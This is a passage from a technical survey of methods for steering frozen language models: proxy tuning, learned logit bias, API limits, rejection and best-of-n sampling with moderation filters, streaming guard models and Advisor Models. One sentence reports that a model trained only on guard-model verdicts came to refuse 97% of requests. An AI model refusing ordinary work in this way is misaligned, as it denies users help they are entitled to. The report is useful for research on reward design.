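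The method first selects a small, varied set of training examples, skipping any example whose input, or whose output from the untuned small model, is too close to that of one already selected. It then queries the large model on the selected examples and fits the Gaussian process to the returned logits. While the small model trains, the Gaussian process predicts the large model's logits, and the method queries the large model only when the prediction's variance is above a threshold.

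With the two Llama 2 models, this took 1.38% of the queries that Consistent Proxy Tuning needs. Average accuracy over eleven datasets was slightly higher:

| Method | Average accuracy | Training queries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, untuned | 55.92% | none |
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned, used alone | 85.33% | none |
| Proxy tuning | 84.92% | none |
| Consistent Proxy Tuning | 86.41% | 100% |
| Gaussian process | 86.85% | 1.38% |
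| Llama 2 13B, fine-tuned directly | 88.58% | not applicable |

Fine-tuning the small model accounts for nearly all of the rise from 55.92% to 86.85% that Xie and colleagues emphasise. The large model and the Gaussian process together add 1.5 percentage points. The method learned mostly from the labelled examples, which may also explain why it still worked on one dataset when the Gaussian process had only two of the large model's answers to learn from.

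The saving applies only to training, because every prediction still requires the large model's logits, as in IPA and proxy tuning. Xie and colleagues also ran the method on a commercial API, Alibaba's Qwen-Plus, which returned the top five log-probabilities. After 31 training queries, accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 90.91% to 93.45%, or seven more correct answers out of 275.

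The model can answer every question in the eleven datasets with one token. Even in SST-2, which concerns sentiment, it only has to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, not write them. Steering longer text would be much harder for the Gaussian process, because it would have to predict logits for thousands of possible tokens at each step instead of for a few answer options.

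## Learned logit bias and the settings that commercial APIs allow

Most of the controllers described so far need next-token probabilities at every step. GPT-3's API used to supply these for the top 100 tokens, but the APIs for the leading commercial models of late 2026 provide much less access. Learned logit bias is a simpler controller that needs token probabilities only while it is learning, but some providers no longer offer even the access it needs.

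### What the APIs allow now

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top-p (the cut-off for nucleus sampling) from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much hidden reasoning a model writes before it answers. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna have the "none" setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so those two never return log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms this for Astra, but its November entry on GPT-6.2 doesn't mention log-probabilities.

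Support for logit bias is less clear. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its text APIs, still lists a logit bias setting with values from −100 to 100 and an option to return up to 20 log-probabilities per token. The page's example model is GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI warns that support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models, so GPT-6.2 may accept neither setting. A third-party summary, *openai chat completions*, lists logit bias among the settings that OpenAI's reasoning models up to GPT-5.2 reject. But it also lists log-probabilities as rejected, and users have obtained those from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the summary is not very reliable.

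Some of these users compared results in the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum. In one user's tests, GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities for up to five candidates per token. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more candidates caused a server error. Another user later got log-probabilities for 20 candidates from GPT-5.4. A controller that depends on these log-probabilities can stop working without any announced change.

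Anthropic is stricter. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k. A request that supplies the beginning of the model's reply returns an error, which rules out the blockwise version of Controlled Decoding, because that method has to hand a partly written reply back to the model. Anthropic also runs an endpoint that accepts requests written for OpenAI's API, but according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores logit bias and log-probability settings. A developer who sends it a list of biases gets an unsteered answer and no error message.

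There is little evidence about which settings Google's API allows. In the forum post *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user reports that Google's OpenAI-compatible endpoint rejected a request for log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash. That model is old, and the error may not occur with Google's main API.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the easiest to steer. Cohen and colleagues cite documentation for a logit bias setting in vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp, three programs for running such models, and in Fireworks, a service that hosts them.

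### Should providers expose logits?

OpenAI doesn't explain the restriction in its GPT-6 guide. One published reason for restricting log-probabilities is that they can leak confidential details of a model.

In *Logits Are All We Need to Adapt Closed Models* (2025), Hiranandani and colleagues argue for more access to closed models' logits. Lu and colleagues' GPT-3 experiments give this view some support, because their adapter used only GPT-3's token probabilities yet reduced toxicity more than fine-tuning GPT-3 on non-toxic text did.

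Access to logits would also help people who want harmful text. An and colleagues warn that a controller is easier to misuse if it needs only logits, with no training or second model.

The answer's logits might not be enough to steer a reasoning model. According to Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on Azure, reasoning models use hidden reasoning tokens to produce the answer, and the API does not return these tokens. An outside controller could not score or change them.

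### Learning one list of biases

Cohen and colleagues' fixed list has one bias for each token in the vocabulary. A program learns these biases in one pass:

1. The base model replies to N prompts, and the program records the probability of each token the model chose.
2. A reward function scores each finished reply.
3. The program picks P random positions in each reply.
4. For every token y in the vocabulary, it computes an estimate Z(y) from the positions where y appears.
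5. It turns the estimates into biases.

The estimate is

Z(y) = (1/NP) Σ exp(r/τ) / p(y | preceding text)

where the sum runs over the sampled positions at which the model chose y. Here r is the reward of the whole reply, and a smaller τ means stronger control. The bias is

δ(y) = log(α + Z(y)) − c

where α is a small constant and c is the average of log(α + Z) over the vocabulary.

The ideal correction to a token's logit, as in the section on Controlled Decoding, is the logarithm of the average exp(r/τ) over the base model's continuations. Z(y) estimates the same average across all contexts, as if someone had inserted y at a random position in a random reply. Dividing by the probability corrects for how often the model samples each token. A token with a probability of 0.1 comes up one time in ten, so each appearance counts as ten.

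Suppose exp(r/τ) is 1 for a positive text and 0 for any other. The program samples eight positions, and at each one the base model gives "good" a probability of 0.25 and "bad" a probability of 0.75. The model chooses "good" twice, and both texts end up positive. It chooses "bad" six times, and three of those texts end up positive. Then

Z(good) = (1/8) × 2/0.25 = 1

Z(bad) = (1/8) × 3/0.75 = 0.5

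These are the shares of texts that end positively after each word. Ignoring α, the bias for "good" is 0.69 higher than the bias for "bad". This doubles the odds of "good" and raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.40.

The method needs no gradients and uses only the chosen token's probability. But the estimates for rare tokens are noisy, because a single appearance of a token with a probability of 0.001 counts as a thousand appearances. The constant α reduces this noise by pulling biases based on little data towards a common value.

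Rare tokens cause another problem when the reward counts only successes. A token that appears only in failed replies and a token that never appears both have a Z of 0, so they get the same bias. In detoxification, an insult could therefore get the same penalty as a harmless word that the base model never used.

### Why "not bad" defeats a fixed bias

A single list of biases is optimal if the ideal corrections follow the same pattern everywhere:

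ideal correction(context, y) = δ(y) + c(context)

The second term is the same for every token, so the softmax cancels it and it can vary with the context. But the difference between any two tokens' corrections must be the same in every context.

Sentiment does not meet this condition. After "The film was", "good" usually leads to a positive review and "bad" to a negative one, but after "The film was not", the reverse is true. In the made-up example below, the base model gives each word a probability of 0.5 in both contexts, and the first context is nine times as common as the second.

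| Text so far | Positive after "good" | Positive after "bad" | Positive, unsteered | Positive, fixed bias | Positive, ideal correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The film was | 90% | 10% | 50% | 76% | 82% |
| The film was not | 10% | 90% | 50% | 24% | 82% |

The fixed bias comes from the averages over both contexts, which are 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for "good" and 0.18 for "bad". It raises the probability of "good" from 0.50 to 0.82 in both contexts. The share of positive reviews rises from 50% to about 70% overall, but after "not" it falls by half, because the steered model is more likely to write "not good" than "not bad". Reward-Augmented Decoding can avoid this mistake because its reward model reads the whole text, including "not".

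Toxicity probably fits the condition better, since many insults are unwelcome in almost any sentence. But a fixed penalty would also make a model less likely to quote an insult in order to condemn it.

Cohen and colleagues also prove how much improvement a fixed list guarantees when the condition holds only approximately:

improvement in average reward ≥ (V/R)(1 − e^(−R/τ)) − R · ε · √(T/8)

The reward lies between 0 and R, V is the reward's average variance across the base model's replies to the same prompt, and T is the length of a reply in tokens. The number ε measures how much the ideal corrections differ from the fixed list, over the whole vocabulary at once.

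This guarantee is weak for long replies. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the first term cannot exceed 0.25. In a 941-token reply, the second term cancels that maximum once ε reaches 0.023. In a 20-token continuation, the length used in the toxicity benchmark, ε can rise to about 0.16 before this happens.

### Results on mathematics and answer length

Cohen and colleagues tested their method on three open models and did not measure sentiment or toxicity. In the first experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered questions from MATH (competition problems), GSM8K (school mathematics), and GPQA (graduate-level science), with a reward for correct answers.

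| Benchmark | Questions | Unsteered | Learned bias | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 30.30% | 33.14% | 142 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 33.89% | 34.80% | 12 |
| GPQA | 45 | 22.20% | 28.90% | 3 |

Only the improvement on MATH is clearly larger than chance would produce. Cohen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model by reinforcement learning, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights (here about ten million). They found that fine-tuning worked better overall, although on GPQA it gained only one more correct answer than the learned bias did.

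The biases change how likely each token is, but they do not supply any mathematics. Cohen and colleagues measured these changes in the steered replies. Of the 5,739 different tokens that appeared, the biases made 137 more likely and 5,602 less likely. The tokens with the largest increases included a marker that ends the text and the word "Problem", which also ended the reply in this setup. Those with the largest decreases included "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson".

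The model tended to keep writing after its answer, as if copying a web page of exercises, and the biases helped it stop. They also discouraged names such as "Alice" and "Kevin", which belong to particular word problems. A few of the encouraged tokens, such as "User", look like artifacts of the sample.

Control over individual tokens seems to matter. When Cohen and colleagues sorted the vocabulary into 32 groups of similar-looking tokens and learned one bias per group, accuracy stayed close to that of the unsteered model.

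In the second experiment, the reward was the logarithm of the maximum length divided by the actual length, so shorter replies scored higher. Cohen and colleagues chose the control strength that shortened replies most without lowering accuracy on a separate set of problems. The table gives the average number of tokens per reply on MATH.

| Model | Unsteered | Learned bias | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
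| Gemma 2 9B | 316 | 299 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 941 | 864 | 466 |
| Qwen3 4B | 1,018 | 1,018 | 276 |

The learned bias shortened replies by 5% on Gemma and 8% on Llama, and had almost no effect on Qwen. Stronger control shortened them further, but the model stopped before finishing its working and made more mistakes, since a fixed bias affects necessary steps as well as padding.

In all of these experiments, Cohen and colleagues ran the models in vLLM and changed the logits there, rather than using a commercial provider's logit bias setting. Their list of biases for Llama has about 128,000 entries, which a developer using OpenAI's setting would have to send with each request. Only about 1.3% of the entries, or roughly 1,700 tokens, are more than five times the median size. A list of just those tokens would be more practical, but it would be a different controller from the one they tested.

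Learning the list is another obstacle. The estimator needs log-probabilities, which GPT-6 Astra does not return. GPT-6 Luna can return them with reasoning turned off, but that helps only if the model also accepts logit bias.

### SWAI, which uses word counts

An and colleagues' method, SWAI, needs neither a reward nor samples from the base model. It takes its token scores from labelled text:

score = (log-odds of the token in target text − log-odds in other text) / standard error

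The standard error is roughly √(1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the token's counts in the two collections. Suppose the collections are the same size and a word appears 400 times in toxic text and 100 times in non-toxic text. The log-odds differ by about 1.39 and the standard error is 0.11, so the word's toxic score is 12.4. A word that appears four times in toxic text and once in non-toxic text has the same ratio but a score of only 1.2, because the evidence is much weaker.

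At each step, SWAI takes the base model's 100 most likely tokens, selects the 50 with the highest scores for the target, and adds 1.5 to their logits. This multiplies their odds against the other 50 by about 4.5. SWAI cannot run through a logit bias setting because the selection changes at each step. It also needs far more candidates than the 20 log-probabilities listed on OpenAI's reference page. Each word's score stays the same in every context, so SWAI, like a fixed bias, has difficulty with "not bad".

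Dividing by the standard error favours common words. In An and colleagues' table for toxicity, the most "toxic" token is "you", above every swear word. "Her", "woman" and "black" are also in the top 50, while the strongest non-toxic tokens include "the", "government" and "percent". Steering against toxicity with this table therefore favours the vocabulary of news reports and makes harmless sentences about women or Black people less likely.

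SWAI controlled reading level well. GPT-4o, acting as judge, recognised the intended level in 84.5% of texts by Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 37% for prompting alone. Human annotators recognised it in 63% to 78% of texts, depending on the level. Adding 1.0 to the logits instead of 1.5 lowered GPT-4o's recognition rate to 65%, and adding 2.0 or more also lowered it. Accuracy depended on which tokens received which scores, since it fell by 28 to 46 percentage points when An and colleagues shuffled the scores among the tokens.

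For toxicity, An and colleagues steered outputs towards toxic text for some prompts and non-toxic text for others. GPT-4o again judged the results. In the rows for prompting and SWAI, precision is the share of toxic outputs that were meant to be toxic, and recall is the share of outputs meant to be toxic that were toxic. F1 combines the two.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
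| Prompting | 50.25% | 100.00% | 0.50% | 0.010 |
| GeDi | 52.56% | 54.92% | 52.56% | 0.461 |
| DExperts | 76.92% | 72.22% | 58.28% | 0.585 |
| SWAI | 78.33% | 97.56% | 38.46% | 0.552 |

These results provide little evidence about detoxification. The prompted model's precision of 100% means that it never wrote toxic text when the target was non-toxic, so SWAI could not improve on it there. SWAI's advantage over prompting comes entirely from writing toxic text on request, which it did for 38% of the toxic targets.

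The comparison between methods also favors SWAI. The reported figures imply that half of the targets were toxic in the prompting test but only about 35% in the SWAI test, and non-toxic targets are much easier. With an even split, SWAI's accuracy would be about 69%.

DExperts' higher F1 is misleading for a different reason. The F1 scores for GeDi and DExperts appear to be averages over toxic and non-toxic targets, while SWAI's covers toxic targets alone. Averaged the same way, SWAI's F1 would be about 0.70.

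## Sampling several answers and filtering out toxic ones

A developer whose API returns only text can still steer a model by choosing which of its answers to use. In rejection sampling, the program discards any answer that a classifier flags and requests another. In best-of-n sampling, it requests n answers, scores each one and keeps the one with the highest reward. Neither method needs log-probabilities, a logit bias or a partly written reply, so both work with models such as GPT-6 Astra, whose API doesn't support most of the controllers described so far.

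### Rejecting an answer and drawing again

Suppose a share a of the base model's answers to a prompt pass the filter. The program always draws at least once, and with probability 1 − a it has to start again. The expected number of draws N therefore satisfies

N = 1 + (1 − a) · N

which gives N = 1/a. When 95% of answers pass, the program needs 1.05 draws on average, and when 20% pass, it needs five. Difficult prompts dominate the average over many prompts. If one prompt has a pass rate of 90% and another 10%, the program needs 5.6 draws per answer on average, although the combined pass rate of 50% would suggest two.

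Rejection sampling divides the probability of each passing answer by the pass rate a, which preserves their relative probabilities, and gives every other answer a probability of zero. This makes log(q/p) equal to −log a for every answer that can appear. The KL divergence is the average of that logarithm, so it is also −log a, or 1.61 for a pass rate of 20%. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) shows that no method whose answers always pass can stay closer to the base model.

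Blocking bad words during generation gives a different result than rejection sampling. Suppose a model begins half its answers with "Honestly" and half with "Overall", and an insult follows "Honestly" 90% of the time and never follows "Overall". A controller that removes the insult from the list of candidate tokens leaves the two openings equally common. Rejection sampling discards 90% of the answers that begin with "Honestly", so about 9% of the answers it returns begin that way.

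### Keeping the best of n answers

To find how far best-of-n moves the output from the base model, rank all possible answers by reward. Let u be the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. For one random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a u below some value t only if all n do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Its probability density is therefore n · uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio:

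KL = E[log(n · uⁿ⁻¹)] = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n answers.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers treated as exact, is only an upper bound, because the same answer can come up more than once. In their example, a model has two answers, one good and one bad, and gives each half the time. With n = 4, the program returns the good answer 15 times out of 16, and the true divergence is 0.46, while the formula gives 0.64. The true divergence in this example never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, however large n becomes. For long answers the bound is usually close, since a model rarely writes the same long text twice.

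Beirami and colleagues also give a limit of n/(n + 1) on how often the selected answer can score higher than a fresh one from the base model on the same reward, because the fresh answer has one chance in n + 1 of being the best. The last two columns below give the chance that at least one of the n answers is good.

| n | KL bound | Highest possible win rate | If 20% of answers are good | If 0.5% are good |
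|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 59% | 2% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% | 97% | 8% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% | over 99.9% | 27% |

Rejection sampling and best-of-n leave the base model's token probabilities unchanged, so each answer stays as fluent as the base model wrote it. Strong weighted decoding, by contrast, can push a model into text it would almost never write. Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model, since n · uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. If the base model produces a garbled answer once in 10,000 tries, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in 10,000.

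The same limit applies to good answers, so selection fails when they are rare. Kim and colleagues tested such a case with a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on short stories. The model had to continue a negative opening and end with a highly positive sentence. It succeeded about once in 200 tries, so rejection sampling would need about 200 draws per story.

Kim and colleagues raised the pass rate to 31% by training a copy of the model to write happy endings and then filtering the copy's output. Someone with a frozen model cannot train it, but can ask for a happy ending in the prompt and filter the replies. When Kim and colleagues tried prompting, more stories passed, but the stories turned positive too early and were more alike than the base model's own successful stories.

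A larger n also makes the program more likely to pick an answer that the reward model scores too highly, and the developer pays for every answer the program throws away.

### What a filter misses and what it wrongly blocks

So far the filter has made no mistakes. Suppose instead that 5% of a model's answers are toxic, and that the filter misses 10% of the toxic answers and wrongly blocks 5% of the clean ones. Out of 10,000 answers:

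| | Toxic | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 50 | 9,025 | 9,075 |
| Blocked | 450 | 475 | 925 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,075 answers that pass, 50 (0.55%) are toxic, about a ninth of the share before filtering. But 475 of the 925 blocked answers (51%) are clean. Redrawing the blocked answers brings the average to 1.1 draws per answer and does not change the 0.55%, because every new answer goes through the same filter.

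The filter would score much worse on a benchmark with 25 continuations per prompt. If toxic answers occurred independently, the filter would lower the toxicity probability from 72% to about 13%.

The results also depend on how often the base model gives toxic answers. If only 0.1% of its answers are toxic, 98% of the answers the same filter blocks are clean. If a hostile prompt makes half of the answers toxic, 9.5% of those that pass are toxic. A filter that works well on ordinary requests can therefore let through far more toxic answers when someone is trying to provoke the model.

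### Current moderation classifiers

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model, omni-moderation, which it built on GPT-4o and introduced in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). The model scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories and gives a yes-or-no flag for each category and for the text as a whole. It has no category for general toxicity. The closest are harassment and hate, so an answer that is merely rude may pass.

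OpenAI's current moderation guide shows how to request these scores together with an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer who requests several answers through the Chat Completions API gets a separate moderation result for each, which is enough for best-of-n selection. OpenAI advises against blocking answers automatically based on their scores. A refusal can trigger a flag because it discusses the harmful request, and OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the moderation model, so a threshold that works now may need adjusting later.

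In *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), OpenAI reports the model's accuracy as AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the model flags. A stricter threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, and AUPRC summarises performance across all thresholds in one number, with 1 as a perfect score. The model scored highest for sexual content, at 0.95. It scored 0.83 for harassment and 0.79 for hate, but only 0.64 for threatening harassment and 0.71 for threatening hate.

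These tests date from the model's release in September 2024, so they don't include text from current models. AUPRC also does not show how many harmful texts the default flag misses, so developers have to measure that on their own data.

Meta gives more usable figures for Llama Guard 4, an open model that labels text as safe or unsafe. According to documentation hosted by NVIDIA, the model caught 69% of unsafe English answers in Meta's test and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. If those rates held for toxic answers in the example above, 1.8% of the answers that passed would be toxic, and 75% of the blocked ones would be clean.

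A newer open guard model, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for text whose safety depends on the context or on an application's rules. Developers can count such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares guard models by F1, which combines precision and recall, on seven sets of English answers. The largest Qwen3Guard, with eight billion parameters, averaged 83.9, compared with 79.9 for WildGuard and 67.5 for Llama Guard 4.

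Qwen3Guard's average F1 of 83.9 uses whichever mode did better on each test set, but strict mode alone averages 83.6. F1 varies much more between test sets, from about 70 to 94, partly because the sets define unsafe text differently.

A guard model is a poor reward by itself because a refusal is usually the safest answer. When the Qwen Team trained a four-billion-parameter model with Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the only reward, the model's refusal rate rose from 13% to 97%. Best-of-n with the same reward would also favour refusals, but it could only select refusals that the model already generates.

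### Comparisons with token-level steering

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, compared best-of-10 with their own token-level controller, SConE. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, SConE uses a small auxiliary model to draft a continuation and a classifier to score its toxicity. It then uses the classifier's gradient to estimate how similar continuations would score. SConE multiplies each token's probability by the estimated chance of a non-toxic ending, then rescales the probabilities. It therefore needs the base model's token probabilities and the classifier's weights, whereas best-of-10 needs only text and scores.

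The experiment used Llama 3.2 1B as the base model, with 200 toxic and 200 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The table gives toxicity probabilities based on ten continuations per prompt instead of 25.

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | All prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10% | 64.5% | 37.25% | 12.18 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 4.5% | 2.75% | 15.46 |
| SConE | 0.5% | 0% | 0.25% | 14.88 |

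Best-of-10 removes most of the toxicity, even on toxic prompts. It left 11 of the 400 prompts with a toxic continuation, and SConE left one. The classifier that steered both methods also scored their outputs, so both results probably look better than they would under an independent evaluator. SConE may benefit more, because it also follows the classifier's gradient.

Perplexity rose with best-of-10 even though the method only selects among the model's answers without changing them. The least toxic continuations were presumably less predictable than average, especially after an abusive prompt.

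Ahmed and colleagues also steered the model toward toxic text. On non-toxic prompts, where toxic text is rare, best-of-10 raised the probability of toxicity from 10% to 37%, while SConE raised it to 88%. SConE could produce text that the base model rarely writes, but this made its output much less predictable, with a perplexity of 23.87 over all prompts, compared with 13.97 for best-of-10.

An older experiment used separate classifiers for filtering and judging. To produce each continuation, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, sampled up to four candidates from a model with 1.4 billion parameters. They kept the first one that their own classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity, or the lowest-scoring of the four if none qualified. Perspective then scored 25 of these filtered continuations per prompt.

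| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filter, up to four draws | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| PPLM with filter | 0.03 | 0.23 |

Filtering clearly beat PPLM, but PPLM is a weak baseline, since later controllers such as DExperts remove far more toxicity. The last row is more useful in practice because it shows that a filter can also improve the output of a model that another controller already steers. The other controller also makes passing answers more common, so the filter needs fewer samples.

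As described earlier, best-of-n also beat token-level control when Mudgal and colleagues steered for helpfulness and harmlessness.

### Filtering an answer while the user reads it

Many chat applications stream their answers, displaying each piece of text as soon as the model writes it. Best-of-n cannot do this, because the program cannot select an answer until all n are complete. Blockwise selection shortens the wait to one block.

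Rejection sampling has a similar problem. When a developer streams an answer from OpenAI's API, the moderation scores arrive only after the full text, when the user may have already read it. The developer can either hold back the answer until the check is complete, which removes the benefit of streaming, or check the answer in parts.

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard labels each new token as safe, controversial or unsafe given the text so far, using a small classifier added to the guard model's last layer. To avoid false alarms, it flags an answer only after two unsafe or controversial tokens in a row. Its average F1 is about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete answers.

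To train it, the Qwen Team had to find the token at which each unsafe answer first becomes unsafe. They cut the answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. If the full-answer guard classified at least 85% of the continuations as unsafe or controversial, a larger model then checked whether the unfinished text was already unsafe by itself. The team took the first token that met both conditions as the point where the answer became unsafe. Without the second condition, the guard being trained would have learned to flag harmless openings that often lead to harmful text.

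In about 86% of 813 test answers, the first flagged token fell within the first sentence that human annotators had marked as unsafe. Detection was slower when the text included a model's reasoning, with about 67% of cases caught within 128 tokens. A correct flag can still come too late to hide the beginning of an insult.

*SentGuard* (2026) deals with this by holding the answer in a short buffer and checking it one sentence at a time. The user waits slightly longer, but the guard can judge a full sentence instead of a fragment. StreamGuard, the method in *Predict, Don't React* (2026), forecasts from an unfinished answer whether the rest will be harmful, much as the value function in Controlled Decoding predicts a reward. This can stop an answer before anything harmful appears, but it can also stop one that would have been harmless.

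Streaming also limits what a program can do after the filter flags text. Once the user has read the first few sentences, the program cannot replace the answer with a new sample without the user noticing. It can stop, or it can return to the last safe sentence and sample a new continuation from there, but the second option requires an API that accepts a partly written reply.

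## Advisor Models, which steer through written advice

Best-of-n sampling can only choose among the answers that the base model gives. A better prompt can change those answers, and it needs no extra access because every text API accepts a prompt. An Advisor Model is a small language model that reads each request and adds a few sentences of advice to the prompt, which the frozen base model then answers. During training, a reward function scores the answer, and reinforcement learning adjusts the advisor's weights. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) developed the method in *How to Train Your Advisor* and tested it on models as recent as GPT-5.2.

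### Two forerunners

The method in *RLPrompt* learns a single prompt of two or five tokens. Its controller is a small trainable layer inside a frozen language model, such as the 82-million-parameter distilGPT-2. After training, the method discards the layer and uses the same prompt for every input.

In the first of two sentiment experiments, RoBERTa-large, an older model that fills in blanks, classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. It got 92.5% right with a learned five-token prompt and 82.8% with a hand-written one. The reward was computed from the model's probabilities for the label words, so this experiment needed access to more than the model's text output.

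In the second, GPT-2 XL rewrote Yelp reviews to give them the opposite sentiment. The program sampled 32 rewrites of each sentence and kept the one with the highest reward, which combined scores for the new sentiment and for preserving the original content. The learned prompts raised the content score from 37.4 with no prompt to 72.1, compared with 64.2 for hand-written prompts. They didn't improve the sentiment score, which was 94.2 out of 100 with the learned prompts and 94.8 with no prompt, presumably because the best of 32 rewrites nearly always had the right tone.

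Most of the learned prompts were gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Restricting the search to fluent prompts lowered the content score to 52.4. The gibberish prompts often worked on other models too, especially when a prompt learned on a small model was used on a larger one.

*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed prompt with a separate hint for each input. To help ChatGPT summarise a news article, a small T5 model lists keywords the summary should mention. The T5 model first learns from examples labelled with keywords from reference summaries. Reinforcement learning then rewards it when the wording of ChatGPT's summary overlaps with the reference.

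With 1,000 to 4,000 training articles, the hints raised ChatGPT's overlap scores by one or two points. Reinforcement learning improved similarity in meaning less, and the reward did not include that measure. Advisor Models drop both the labelled hints and the fixed format, so the advisor can write any advice that earns a reward.

### One update of the advisor

Asawa and colleagues train the advisor with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for the same request, and the base model answers once with each. GRPO then compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives the formula as

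advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a user wants a review of a hotel where the lift was broken, and the reward is how positive the review is, from 0 to 1. The advice and scores below are made up.

| Advice | Score of the answer | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything that went wrong. | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.34 |
| Give both sides. | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
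| Keep the tone friendly. | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Open with the porter who carried the bags upstairs. | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.34 |

The mean is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is 0.224 and the last advantage is 0.3/0.224 = 1.34. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages depend on how a program computes the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of squared differences by three instead of four gives advantages of −1.16, −0.39, 0.39 and 1.16.

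GRPO then makes every token of the last two pieces of advice more likely and every token of the first two less likely, with three times as much weight on the first and fourth pieces as on the second and third. It also limits how far one update can usefully move a token's probability. The group's mean reward is the baseline, so no critic is needed to predict one. Training needs only the base model's text because no gradient passes through that model.

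If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that request. Scores that differ only slightly, such as 0.502, 0.504, 0.506 and 0.508, produce practically the same advantages as in the table, even though the differences may be entirely due to chance, since the base model's answer varies even when the advice doesn't. Averaging the scores of several answers to each piece of advice would reduce this noise, but Asawa and colleagues found the additional calls too expensive.

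### Tax questions, and the damage an untrained advisor can do

In one test, Asawa and colleagues had a model calculate a person's tax bill or refund from a tax profile and the full filing instructions. They used 100 questions from the easiest level, 75 for training and 25 for testing, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The base model drafted an answer, the advisor commented on the draft, and the base model revised it.

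| GPT-4.1 mini on tax questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 64.8% |
| With an untrained advisor | 52.0% |
| With a fixed prompt optimised by GEPA | 58.4% |
| With a trained advisor | 76.8% |

The untrained advisor lowered GPT-4.1 mini's score by nearly 13 percentage points, presumably because poor comments led it to change correct drafts. The model also got a second attempt with the untrained advisor, so a second attempt alone does not explain the later gain.

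Asawa and colleagues then attached the trained advisor to GPT-5.2, which was not used in training, and accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. However, the test had only 25 questions, so the gain amounts to four or five more correct answers. The percentages only make sense as averages over repeated runs on the same questions.

An untrained advisor also did harm in a second test. The base model was a coding agent, which fixes bugs by running a series of commands, and the advisor's task was to make it faster. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2% of the bugs and took 19.1 steps on average. With an untrained advisor, it took 13.7 steps but fixed only 52.6%. With a trained advisor, it took 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2%. For one bug, the untrained advisor wrote a long list of general suggestions, while the trained one recommended a single command to search the code for the relevant word.

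The same advisor reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a 17% reduction. The abstract gives a 24.6% reduction for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Advice does not help when the advisor has nothing to add. For example, training a seven-billion-parameter advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's performance on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems.

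### Hidden preferences in review writing

The experiment closest to controlling tone asked for reviews of books and films for five named users. Each user had a preferred length between 10 and 1,000 words, which the prompt never mentioned. The reward was

reward = 1 / (1 + |actual length − preferred length| / preferred length)

so a 20-word review for someone who wanted 10 words earned 0.5. The advisor could find out the preferences only through these scores.

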